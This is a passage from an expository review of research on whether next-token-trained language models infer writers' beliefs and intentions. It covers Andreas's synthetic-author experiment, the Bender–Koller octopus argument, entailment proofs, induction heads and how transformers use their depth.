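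p(next word | text so far) = Σ p(next word | text so far, s) × p(s | text so far).

The last factor is the probability of each state of mind given what the writer has written so far. The factor before it is the probability that someone in that state would write this word next. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people have written anything like this, so a model can't rely on having been trained on that sentence. To continue it plausibly, the model needs a way to predict what else a person with that belief would think.

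The equation gives the right probabilities but doesn't specify how a network should compute them. An enormous table listing every possible context would also give the right probabilities, without containing anything like a belief. But almost any passage longer than a few words is new, so a network with limited parameters has to treat different passages alike when their likely continuations are similar. One way to do that is to keep a compact estimate of the writer's state. Only experiments can show whether networks do this.

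Andreas distinguishes the claim that models infer a writer's beliefs and goals from the claim that these inferences shape what the models write. The distinction matters because, as Kwon's probes suggest, a network can hold such information without using it.

Andreas also admits that the three steps simplify how text is produced, since moods affect writing, some text has no particular purpose, and software produces some of it. A model also starts generating text without a settled state of mind. Each word it samples narrows down the kind of author who could have written the passage, and later words have to fit that author.

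### An encyclopedia with three kinds of author

Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles, and each article has a single author.

Suppose that each set contains ten sentences, that the two sets don't overlap, and that authors pick at random from the sentences they believe. An A-type author then writes any given A sentence with probability 1/10. An O-type author, who has twenty sentences to choose from, writes it with probability 1/20, and a B-type author never writes it.

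Suppose an article opens with an A sentence. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's starting probability by the probability that this type would write the sentence, then rescales the products to add up to 1. The products are 1/3 × 1/10 for A, zero for B and 1/3 × 1/20 for O, so the author is A-type with probability 2/3 and O-type with probability 1/3. A second A sentence raises the odds of A over O from 2:1 to 4:1, and each further A sentence doubles them again.

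| A sentences read so far | Author is A-type | Author is B-type | Author is O-type | Next sentence is from A's set | Loss if it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% | 83% | 2.48 |
| 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 90% | 2.41 |
| 3 | 89% | 0% | 11% | 94% | 2.36 |
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 98% | 2.32 |

A model that ignored the author would give each of the twenty sentences a probability of 1/20, for a constant loss of 3.00. A model told that the author was A-type would have a loss of 2.30. By the third sentence, a model that infers the author's type has closed most of that gap.

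Inferring the author sometimes increases the loss. If an O-type author writes an A sentence and then a B sentence, the model that infers the author gives the B sentence a probability of only 1/60, for a loss of 4.09. But this happens with only one in six second sentences. Averaged over all articles, inferring the author lowers the loss on the second sentence by about 0.24. Training therefore pushes the network to keep track of the author, even though no article names its author.

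In the experiment, Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers, its state, that summarizes what it has read. When the trained network wrote new articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The network therefore reproduced each type in about the right proportion instead of blending the three into an average author.

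Andreas then fitted a linear classifier to the network's state at the fifth token of each article. On new articles, the classifier identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. In the simplified version above, the best possible accuracy after five sentences is 97.9%, because one O-type author in sixteen picks all five from the same set and so looks like an A-type or B-type author. The network's state therefore seems to have held nearly everything the text revealed about its author.

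To test the second claim, Andreas started the network from the average state it had reached on A-type articles and let it write. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise, so the state influenced what it wrote.

The task was very easy, though. A "belief" here is just membership of a list, and the network needed to remember only whether it had seen sentences from one set, the other, or both. The authors had no goals or intent to communicate. The experiment shows that next-token training without labels can produce an internal variable for a hidden property of the author when that property affects the text. It doesn't show how well this works for properties as complicated as a real person's motives.

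### The sentiment neuron and other early evidence

Product reviews are a naturally occurring version of the encyclopedia, because reviewers disagree about the same products but each review is mostly consistent with itself. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. The network's only task was to predict the next byte, which in English is usually a single character. Its training data did not include the star ratings.

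Radford and colleagues found that one of the 4,096 units in the network's state held almost all the information it used to separate praise from complaint. A simple cutoff on that unit classified film reviews from the website IMDB as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this to only 92.9%. When they held the unit at its positive or negative extreme during text generation, the network wrote reviews that praised or complained accordingly, although the negative ones sometimes included a positive remark.

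The network had roughly as many parameters as there were reviews, so the 6ND rule puts its training compute at about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, or about 1/17,000 of GPT-3's. The kind of text probably explains much of why so little compute was enough. A reviewer's verdict affects a large share of the words in a review, so tracking it greatly improves a model's predictions. In general web text, any one aspect of a writer's intent affects far fewer words, so a model may not learn it until much later.

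Sentiment is also easy to infer, because angry reviewers use different words from happy ones. An older method that counted short sequences of words scored 91.9% on the same film reviews, although it needed labelled examples. The unit followed the tone of the passage the network was reading more than an overall judgement of the review. Andreas counts sentiment as a fairly low-level communicative intention, and even that description slightly overstates it.

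Andreas cites tests by Lin and colleagues as evidence about goals. The tests used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead models to repeat popular mistakes. About 38% of the answers were true with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed them to a careful "Professor Smith" who wanted to tell the truth, and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave away the answers. So the models had the information to avoid some of their false answers, but used it only when the text appeared to come from someone trying to be accurate.

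### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

The same reasoning may explain why base models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", though the prompt doesn't include an instruction to name nationalities.

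According to Xie and colleagues, language models become able to learn from examples in a prompt by training on documents that stay consistent over many sentences. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model predicts the later parts better once it has inferred that it is reading a biography. They call a hidden property like this a concept. The examples in a prompt also share a concept, and the model can infer it in the same way.

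In their mathematical version, each training document has a concept θ that sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. The model's prediction is an average over all concepts, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by exp(n × r), where r is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an example under the wrong concept and its probability under the right one. If r is negative, the wrong concept's relative weight shrinks exponentially as n grows.

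Prompts complicate the proof because they join examples in ways that ordinary text doesn't. No biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins could make a wrong concept seem more likely than it should. Xie and colleagues prove that, as examples accumulate, the model's error still becomes as low as possible if each example contains more evidence for the right concept than the joins can supply against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept by 4 to 1, and each join favours a wrong one by at most 2 to 1. Each example then adds net evidence of at least 2 to 1, so ten examples favour the right concept by over 1,000 to 1. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

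The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in training. To test the idea on real networks, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this structure. Both transformers and recurrent networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and they did better with more examples and with longer ones. By removing the concept structure from the data, the researchers showed that the ability depended on it. They also found something the theory did not cover, which is that larger models learned better from prompts than smaller models with the same pre-training loss. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that loss predicts ability regardless of size.

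A later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), describes an analysis that drops most of the account's restrictive assumptions. For text from a mixture of N sources, it bounds the error from not knowing the source by log(N)/τ, where τ is the length of the context. Doubling the context halves the bound, while doubling the number of possible sources raises it only slightly. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model may use only the most probable concept instead of averaging over all of them. Its behaviour could then change suddenly as a prompt grows and a different concept becomes the most probable. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same Bayesian model to steering, or changing a network's output by altering its internal activity, much as Andreas did with the encyclopedia.

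It is less certain how well this explains real models. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists as basic open questions how a model gets its concepts from the training text and how examples lead it to the relevant one. The survey also counts any hidden information that helps with the task as a concept. This definition is so broad that almost any success at in-context learning can be described as Bayesian inference, so a fitting description is weak evidence about what happens inside the network. An induction head, for example, can continue a repeated string by copying, without inferring anything about the document as a whole.

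The concepts in this theory are more like genres than motives. To complete "Marie Curie was", a model has to recognise a pattern but doesn't have to guess what anyone wants. The theory supports the general claim that predicting text rewards inferring its hidden causes, but a writer's beliefs and desires are harder to infer than the format of a list.

### The argument that form cannot teach meaning

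Everything so far assumes that text contains usable evidence about what its writers meant. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that it doesn't. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) traces the dispute to a blog post and a long Twitter argument that some people call the 2018 Semantics Megathread.

Bender and Koller reason as follows:

1. A language model's training data consists only of form, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
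2. Meaning is the relation between form and communicative intent, and communicative intents are about things outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" has an actual window in mind.
3. Form on its own doesn't contain enough information to learn how form relates to something that isn't form.
4. So a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

They say the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant wherever people use it. What a speaker intends can differ a lot from the conventional meaning. When a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants them to pose with a hand inside their coat.

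In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and in time can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only need to sound coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends B instructions for building one. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say on similar occasions, and A is satisfied. Bender and Koller think this exchange succeeds only because A assumes that a sensible reply must come from someone who means something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks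 and asks for help. The octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!"

The octopus in the story has two handicaps. It has never seen a coconut, so it couldn't pick one out from a pile of objects, and it has read only the messages of two people, who probably seldom discussed bears. A language model has only the first handicap, since its training text includes survival guides, physics textbooks and many accounts of bear attacks. GPT-2's failure is weak evidence of an in-principle limit, because a small model could fail for lack of training.

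Andreas accepts that training data is only form, but argues that form contains enough information. Writers' intentions help determine what they write, so the statistics of text contain evidence about those intentions. The network trained on the encyclopedia recovered the author's type even though it appeared nowhere in the data. Bender and Koller concede part of this when they say that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents, but they deny that this is enough. The encyclopedia network learned which sentences go together but nothing about cats.

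### What can be recovered from text in theory

Three papers led by William Merrill replace the thought experiments with mathematics. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from another of Bender and Koller's examples, a model trained on Java code without ever seeing a program run. Critics had replied that code often includes tests. Programmers normally write assertions that hold, so a line such as "assert x == 3" is evidence that the two expressions have the same value. The text therefore contains clues about what the code does.

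To find out how much such clues could reveal, Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets a true answer. If every expression in the language has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can use these answers to represent what each expression means. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to the expression, and uses that string's position as the meaning. "2+6" and "8" get the same position, so the learner treats them as equivalent.

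The method fails when an expression's value depends on context, as it does for variables in code and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages in which a function tests whether a number n is smaller than a secret number M, which might be infinite. If the learner has tried every n up to a million and the answer has always been yes, M could be infinite or it could be a million and one. However many questions the learner asks, it will be wrong about some larger n in at least one of these languages.

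This supports Bender and Koller, but only under the very strict standard that the learner must get every case right, forever. If n can't exceed a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough to find M, because each one can halve the remaining range. Merrill and colleagues expect something similar to hold for English but don't prove it, and they leave open what happens if the learner only has to be right with high probability.

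*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) reached a much more hopeful result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat".

"Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model" begins with an unrealistically simple speaker, who picks at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. After saying "I have two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are certain to be true. "One is orange" is less likely, because some people with two cats have no orange one. If p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y, then x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx). Anyone who has the right probabilities can therefore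 test for entailment without knowing what the sentences mean.

Real people try to be informative, so Merrill and colleagues repeat the proof in 2022 for what they call Gricean speakers. A Gricean speaker says y after x with a probability proportional to exp(α × information − cost), where information is what y tells a listener who has already heard x, cost is roughly the effort of saying it, and α sets how much information matters. After "I have two cats", "I have a cat" adds no information. It is exactly as pointless as saying "I have a cat" twice. If $ marks the end of a text, x entails y if and only if

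p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

For example, suppose that after saying "I have a cat", a speaker is 50 times as likely to stop as to repeat the sentence. Then after saying "I have two cats", the speaker should also be 50 times as likely to stop as to add "I have a cat".

The proof requires exact probabilities, which are hard to get for rare sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences with about 10^10 sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training set. Ten-word sentences would need about 10^17, or ten million such training sets. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but Merrill and colleagues doubted that existing models did so accurately enough. People almost never say the same sentence twice in a row, so getting the probability of such a repetition, p(yy), wrong adds very little to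 a model's training loss.

The result also assumes that speakers never say anything redundant. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, with pairs of sentences that people had labelled for entailment. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory, which predicts that entailed sentences are unlikely continuations. In most of the datasets, they were more likely than other sentences.

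To find out why, Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other text for sentences already entailed by the five before them. Gricean speakers should produce fewer than one such sentence in 20,000. The actual rate was about one in 400 on Wikipedia and one in 50 in one collection of news articles. People repeat themselves for emphasis or to sum up. For example, a reviewer may list everything wrong with some oysters and then say they were disappointing. Merrill and colleagues suggest that such conclusions could explain the reversal, because an explanation makes its conclusion easier to say and to understand. They can't rule out errors in the models' probabilities, and they don't explain why sentences involving "and" and "or" followed the original theory.

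Even when reversed, the test supports the idea that predicting text rewards sensitivity to meaning. On the main datasets, models that predicted ordinary text better were also better at telling entailed sentences from others. Pythia-12B, a base model, improved sharply on three datasets at around a billion training tokens, or about 7 × 10^19 FLOPs. The test used only the probabilities of sentences appearing together, so the models must have learned something about how meaning affects what people write next.

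The 2022 paper also proves a theorem that doesn't assume speakers are Gricean. A relation such as entailment can be recovered from perfect probabilities if any two interpretations of the language that disagree about the relation would lead speakers to produce at least one text with a different probability. This means that what sentences mean has to affect what people say, which is hard to deny and is compatible with the finding that people speak redundantly. But the theorem doesn't provide a method for recovering the relation, and there may be no practical one.

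These positive results contradict the claim that form contains too little information, but they rely on a narrower definition of meaning than Bender and Koller's. The proofs concern relations between sentences, and a system could know every entailment in English without being able to recognise a cat. Bender and Koller could accept the proofs and still say that such a system hasn't learned meaning in their sense.

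### What the words leave out

Communicative intent is a harder target than entailment, because the same sentence can express different intents. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, calculate how often anyone could recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. Let M be the meaning, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes everything from who is speaking to what they said earlier. The uncertainty about M that remains after reading U splits into two parts:

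H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The first part is uncertainty that would remain even for a listener who was present. It is usually small, since people mostly understand each other. The second part is what the context would have settled. From the total, Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on the probability p of recovering the right meaning:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1),

where |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is a correction of at most one bit. With twelve possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty, the ceiling is about 87%. Actual accuracy can be much lower. If the doubt is always between two equally likely meanings, for instance, nobody can do better than 50%. More training data doesn't raise the ceiling, because it comes from the language itself.

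Researchers tested this on pronouns that Mandarin speakers leave out when the listener can tell who is meant. They used about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which had a missing pronoun. Reading the pronoun when it was there and guessing "I" when it wasn't gave the right answer 85% of the time. Classifiers fitted to the internal activity of six models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, did little better, and all stayed below the calculated ceiling of about 93%.

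Cheng and Cotterell conclude that text-only systems learn "provably impoverished" representations of intended meaning. But each model in their pronoun test saw one subtitle at a time, without the lines before it. Their definition of context includes earlier conversation, which a language model normally has. A transcript that includes the question usually shows whether "I have to work" means yes or no. Text also describes a lot of context that isn't speech. A novelist will often mention that a character looked at the clock before answering, and may then explain what the answer meant.

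So the strongest version of the claim that form contains too little information is wrong. Text contains evidence of its writers' opinions, of which statements follow from others, and probably of many intentions. Bender and Koller are still right that text can't give a model direct contact with objects such as coconuts, and that some of what people mean depends on things nobody wrote down. If a speaker points at one of two identical boxes and says "that one", and the transcript doesn't mention the gesture, no amount of training on text will reveal which box the speaker meant.

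## How stacked attention layers learn to use context

The words that reveal a writer's purpose can be far from the word a model has to predict, and attention has to carry the information between them. Researchers best understand how attention does this in a much simpler case, when a name appears for the second time.

### How a transformer copies a name

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) takes an example from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, which introduces a Mrs Dursley. When "Mrs" next appears, "Dursley" is a good guess, and an induction head can make it without any information about who the characters are.

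At every position, an attention head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, then brings in the values from the positions that match best. Copying the name takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an early layer, a head at each position attends to the token just before it and adds a record of that token. The vector at "D", the first token of "Dursley", now contains both "D" and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
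2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" has a query that matches any position whose previous token was "Mrs". The key at "D" matches.
3. The head copies "D" to the current position, which raises the probability of "D" as the next token.

Once "D" is in the text, the same steps retrieve the next piece of the name. They would work equally well for a surname that never appeared in training, because the rule is to repeat whatever came next last time. Olsson and colleagues therefore identify induction heads by giving a model a random string of tokens twice and checking which heads, during the repeat, attend to the token that came next the first time and raise its probability.

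The circuit needs two layers because the key at "D" has to contain information about "Mrs". In the first layer, a head computes that key from the vector for "D" alone, which is the same whatever word came before. Adding a second head to that layer doesn't help, because both heads process the same input in parallel. Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which adds the missing information without an extra layer. One-layer models had barely benefited from longer contexts before this change, but they benefited after it, and deeper models began to benefit earlier in training.

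*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer that learned to label items from examples in its context. Its accuracy stayed at about 50%, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. When the researchers cut the direct connection between the first-layer heads and the output, accuracy fell only to 99.98%, which shows that the first-layer heads contributed almost entirely through the information they passed to the second layer.

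Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 sometimes uses a different two-layer circuit, which finds the earlier "Mrs" first, copies its position, and then moves one place along. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites a proof that a single layer can do the same task if its vectors are exponentially larger, which would be impractical in a language model.

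### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. This is a broader measure of in-context learning than success on a task with worked examples, because it includes any benefit from earlier text.

In models with more than one layer, the benefit rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 in loss means the model typically gives the true token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall training loss. The benefit then stayed at about 0.4 in both small and large models.

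For the 13-billion-parameter model, this window falls at about 2–4 × 10^20 FLOPs by the 6ND rule, around a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Most of the thresholds for emergent abilities that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 were at 10^22 FLOPs or far above. Large models had induction heads long before they could pass the tests for those abilities, so the tests must have required more than induction heads.

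The share of in-context learning that comes from induction heads is less certain, especially in large models. Olsson and colleagues removed individual heads more than 50,000 times across their smaller models. In small models with only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, removing induction heads clearly reduced in-context learning, but some of it could have come from the feed-forward layers working together with attention. The researchers did not remove heads from the large models. They saw induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training, but had only about 15 snapshots of each run.

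They also suggest another explanation, that the sudden change may occur when a network first learns to combine heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other multi-step mechanisms at about the same time. Aoyama and colleagues mention later work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who attribute learning tasks from worked examples to a different set of heads, called function vector heads.

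Copying can also make predictions worse. After the sudden change, models gave a lower probability to the first "Mrs Potter" in the passage, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. But the previous sentence ends with the Dursleys' fear that someone will find out about the Potters, so a reader following the story would be prepared for a different name after "Mrs".

Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At the colon, about 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type, even when the words differed. Both heads also passed the test with repeated random strings.

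Olsson and colleagues suspect that such heads do the same kind of matching on vectors to which earlier layers have added information such as "month" or "animal". If so, a head could in principle connect two sarcastic remarks, provided earlier layers had marked both as sarcastic. But these were a few hand-picked heads, and nobody had traced their circuits in full.

### When the heads form, and what text they need

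Aoyama and colleagues found that the timing depends on how developers arrange the training data. They trained small models with many combinations of B, the number of sequences in a batch, and C, the number of tokens in each sequence. They then added existing models with up to 7 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads begin to form:

tokens ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

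With larger batches, heads form after fewer parameter updates but more tokens. They should form after about 46 million tokens with batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and after about 820 million with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values.

Model size isn't in the formula because it made no significant difference. It does affect the compute. By 820 million tokens, a model with 7 billion parameters has used about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, while one with 70 million has used a hundredth of that. Both should form induction heads at about this point, so even this elementary skill has no single compute threshold. (Baherwani and colleagues did find that larger models learned to continue repeated strings earlier on average, but they measured the models' predictions, which improve slightly later than the attention patterns.)

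Studies of artificial tasks can give quite different timings from studies of natural text. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head appears in a simplified two-layer setting grows with the square of the context length. In Aoyama and colleagues' models, the heads appeared after fewer updates when contexts were longer. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer stretch of natural text is harder to search but also contains more repetition and gives the model more tokens per update.

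The heads needed repetition to form. Aoyama and colleagues generated training text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages, while controlling how often an earlier token came up again and how reliably the same token followed it. When repeats made up 10% of the text, heads formed if the next token matched at least 30% of the time, but not if it matched 10% or 20% of the time. With 10% matching, no heads formed even when 90% of the tokens were repeats. It makes sense that reliability matters more than frequency, because copying an earlier continuation lowers the loss only if that continuation is likely to recur.

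Heads also failed to form, by the main measure, in fully artificial text when each word was independent of the one before. The mix of words mattered only in borderline cases, where heads appeared only if the vocabulary had a few very common words and many rare ones, as real languages do, and the words also fell into categories.

Aoyama and colleagues relate this to a 2022 study by Chan and colleagues, who trained networks to label images. Those networks relied more on examples in their context when similar items came in clusters, when items in a class varied a lot, and when the labels kept changing. Ordinary prose is similar in several ways. A novel may use a character's name twenty times in one chapter and never again, and "she" refers to different people in different scenes. Memorised facts help little with these, so a model has to use the context.

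Even a single task can involve several mechanisms that appear at different times. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, small transformers had to resume an earlier sequence when its label reappeared. A model had to look up the label to predict the first item, but after that it could usually recognise the sequence from the item it had just received. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence well before they learned to restart one, and the two skills used separate circuits. Checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, showed a similar gap on a translation task, where the model learned to predict the second token of an answer earlier in training than the first. This could affect tests of intent that score only the first word of an answer, since a model might learn to continue the right interpretation before it learns to begin one.

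### What extra layers can compute

An induction head needs only two layers, but GPT-3 has 96. A step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can take before predicting a token. A model can exceed this limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, but not when it is tested on the very next word.

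A model can sometimes follow a chain of reasoning with fewer layers than the chain has links. Suppose Ann's mother is Beth, Beth's brother is Carl, Carl's son is Dan and Dan's wife is Eve. One round can establish both that Carl is Ann's uncle and that Eve is Carl's daughter-in-law. A second round combines these to show that Eve is married to Ann's cousin. Each round halves the number of pieces, so the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the chain's length. Four links take two rounds, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten.

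Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that transformers can use this shortcut for two broad kinds of problem. One is keeping track of a system with a limited number of states as it changes, such as five cups that someone keeps swapping around. The other is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve either kind of problem in general for inputs of every length. For tracking a state through n tokens, this number of layers is enough:

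4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle 64 tokens, and one with 80 layers can handle 262,144. Another construction might do better, so these figures aren't upper limits. Making the network wider is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of n.

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training produces anything like this by training transformers on a task much like the cups. At every token the model had to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far, and they recorded how far into the sequence it stayed at least 95% accurate. According to their fitted curves, a model with 6 layers and vectors of 512 numbers can track about 23 shuffles at that accuracy. Doubling the width adds only 7 more, while doubling the depth to 12 layers brings the total to about 55, and 24 layers to about 310.

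These models trained only on shuffles, using 100 million sequences, so the results don't show that ordinary text teaches a model to use its layers this way. The story of Anna's keys has only three or four events that matter, so a model with 32 layers is unlikely to fail such a test because it has too few layers. Too few layers might, however, explain failures on long stories where many characters come and go.

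### How much depth helps in practice

Deeper models usually have more parameters too, which makes it hard to tell what depth itself contributes. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* by making the feed-forward layers narrower as they added layers. They trained models in three sizes, with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, each on about 131 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, models of the same size used the same compute.

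Among the 374-million-parameter models, the one-layer model had almost exactly twice the perplexity of the best, or a loss about 0.69 higher. Adding a second layer closed most of that gap, and going from two layers to four helped much less. The best depth was 5 layers for the smallest model size, 12 for the middle one and 24 for the largest. Eventually, extra layers made the models so narrow that they got worse.

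Petty and colleagues then trained the models further on tasks that required new combinations of familiar parts, such as interpreting "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence after seeing it only as the subject. Deeper models did better, but on three of the four tasks the benefit levelled off after two to six layers. Even the deepest models mostly failed on sentences with unfamiliar structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Deeper models still did better when the researchers compared checkpoints with equal perplexity. This is another exception to the rule that models with the same loss have the same abilities, although these models had extra training on the task.

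Modern models have far more layers than this, and they may not need all of them for reasoning. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model might use depth, of which only the first resembles a chain of inferences: layers could build more abstract representations from simpler ones, make a series of small refinements, or all do roughly the same thing so that their errors average out.

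*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B mostly refine the probabilities of the token being predicted. Skipping one of these layers changed those probabilities but hardly affected the work of later layers or the predictions for later tokens. The model didn't rely more on its later layers for harder mathematics problems or questions that needed more steps of reasoning. Between Qwen models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, layers at the same relative depth corresponded best, as if the larger model had spread similar work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise reports that larger models use more layers effectively, but about the same proportion of the total.

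Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, partly disagree. They used short family stories whose difficulty depended only on the number of steps. In a two-step story, Michael's son John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the text stops where the next word should be "daughter". They read each layer's provisional answer by applying the network's output layer early. In several of the larger models, correct answers started to appear a few layers earlier for stories with fewer steps. Models also generally used more layers to combine information when a story had more steps.

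Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited, and some of their models had post-training. One of these, Phi-4-Reasoning, ranked the right answer first for up to half of the ten-step stories at a middle layer, but for only about 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank line to fill in. A score based on the final output would have missed most of the right answers found at the middle layer.

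In *Functional Depth Is Learned* (November 2026), Kim and Lim studied how layers come to depend on one another during next-token training. They ran small groups of neighbouring layers together and in every smaller combination, then subtracted everything the smaller combinations could explain. This left the joint part, the computation that required the whole group. They compared its size with that of the output of the group's last layer. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this ratio rose during training from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of layers, and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of the output. It rose in all seven models they studied, and removing the joint part harmed predictions more than removing a random vector of the same size.

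This is compatible with the findings of Csordás and colleagues. Kim and Lim measured short runs of layers in models with at most 7 billion parameters, and in the 410-million-parameter Pythia the joint computation was strongest fairly early in the network. Imitation seems to teach transformers to combine layers, mostly in the earlier part of the network. If a larger model passes a test of intent, that is therefore only weak evidence that the test required the extra layers, because the model will also be wider and have seen more text.

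### The same learning phases without attention

Networks other than transformers can also learn from imitation. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small transformers alongside two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry forward a running state, as recurrent networks do, instead of using attention. They trained each design six times with different random seeds, using the same text in the same order for all three designs. They also analysed existing transformers with up to 12 billion parameters.

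Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the probability a model gave to a word from how common the word was, how often it followed the previous four words in the training data, and how similar its meaning was to the words around it. All the models' predictions first came to follow how common words were, then shifted towards what usually follows a short sequence of words, and then changed more slowly. After the first 80 updates, the predictions of the three model designs correlated with one another at 0.93 or more.

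At their peak, the three simple measures explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. They later explained less, especially for the largest transformers, but after the earliest updates they always explained at least half. The larger transformers started to outperform smaller ones on standard tests during the last phase, which suggests that they were using other cues in the text. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the next-word prediction task, more than the architecture, may determine these phases.

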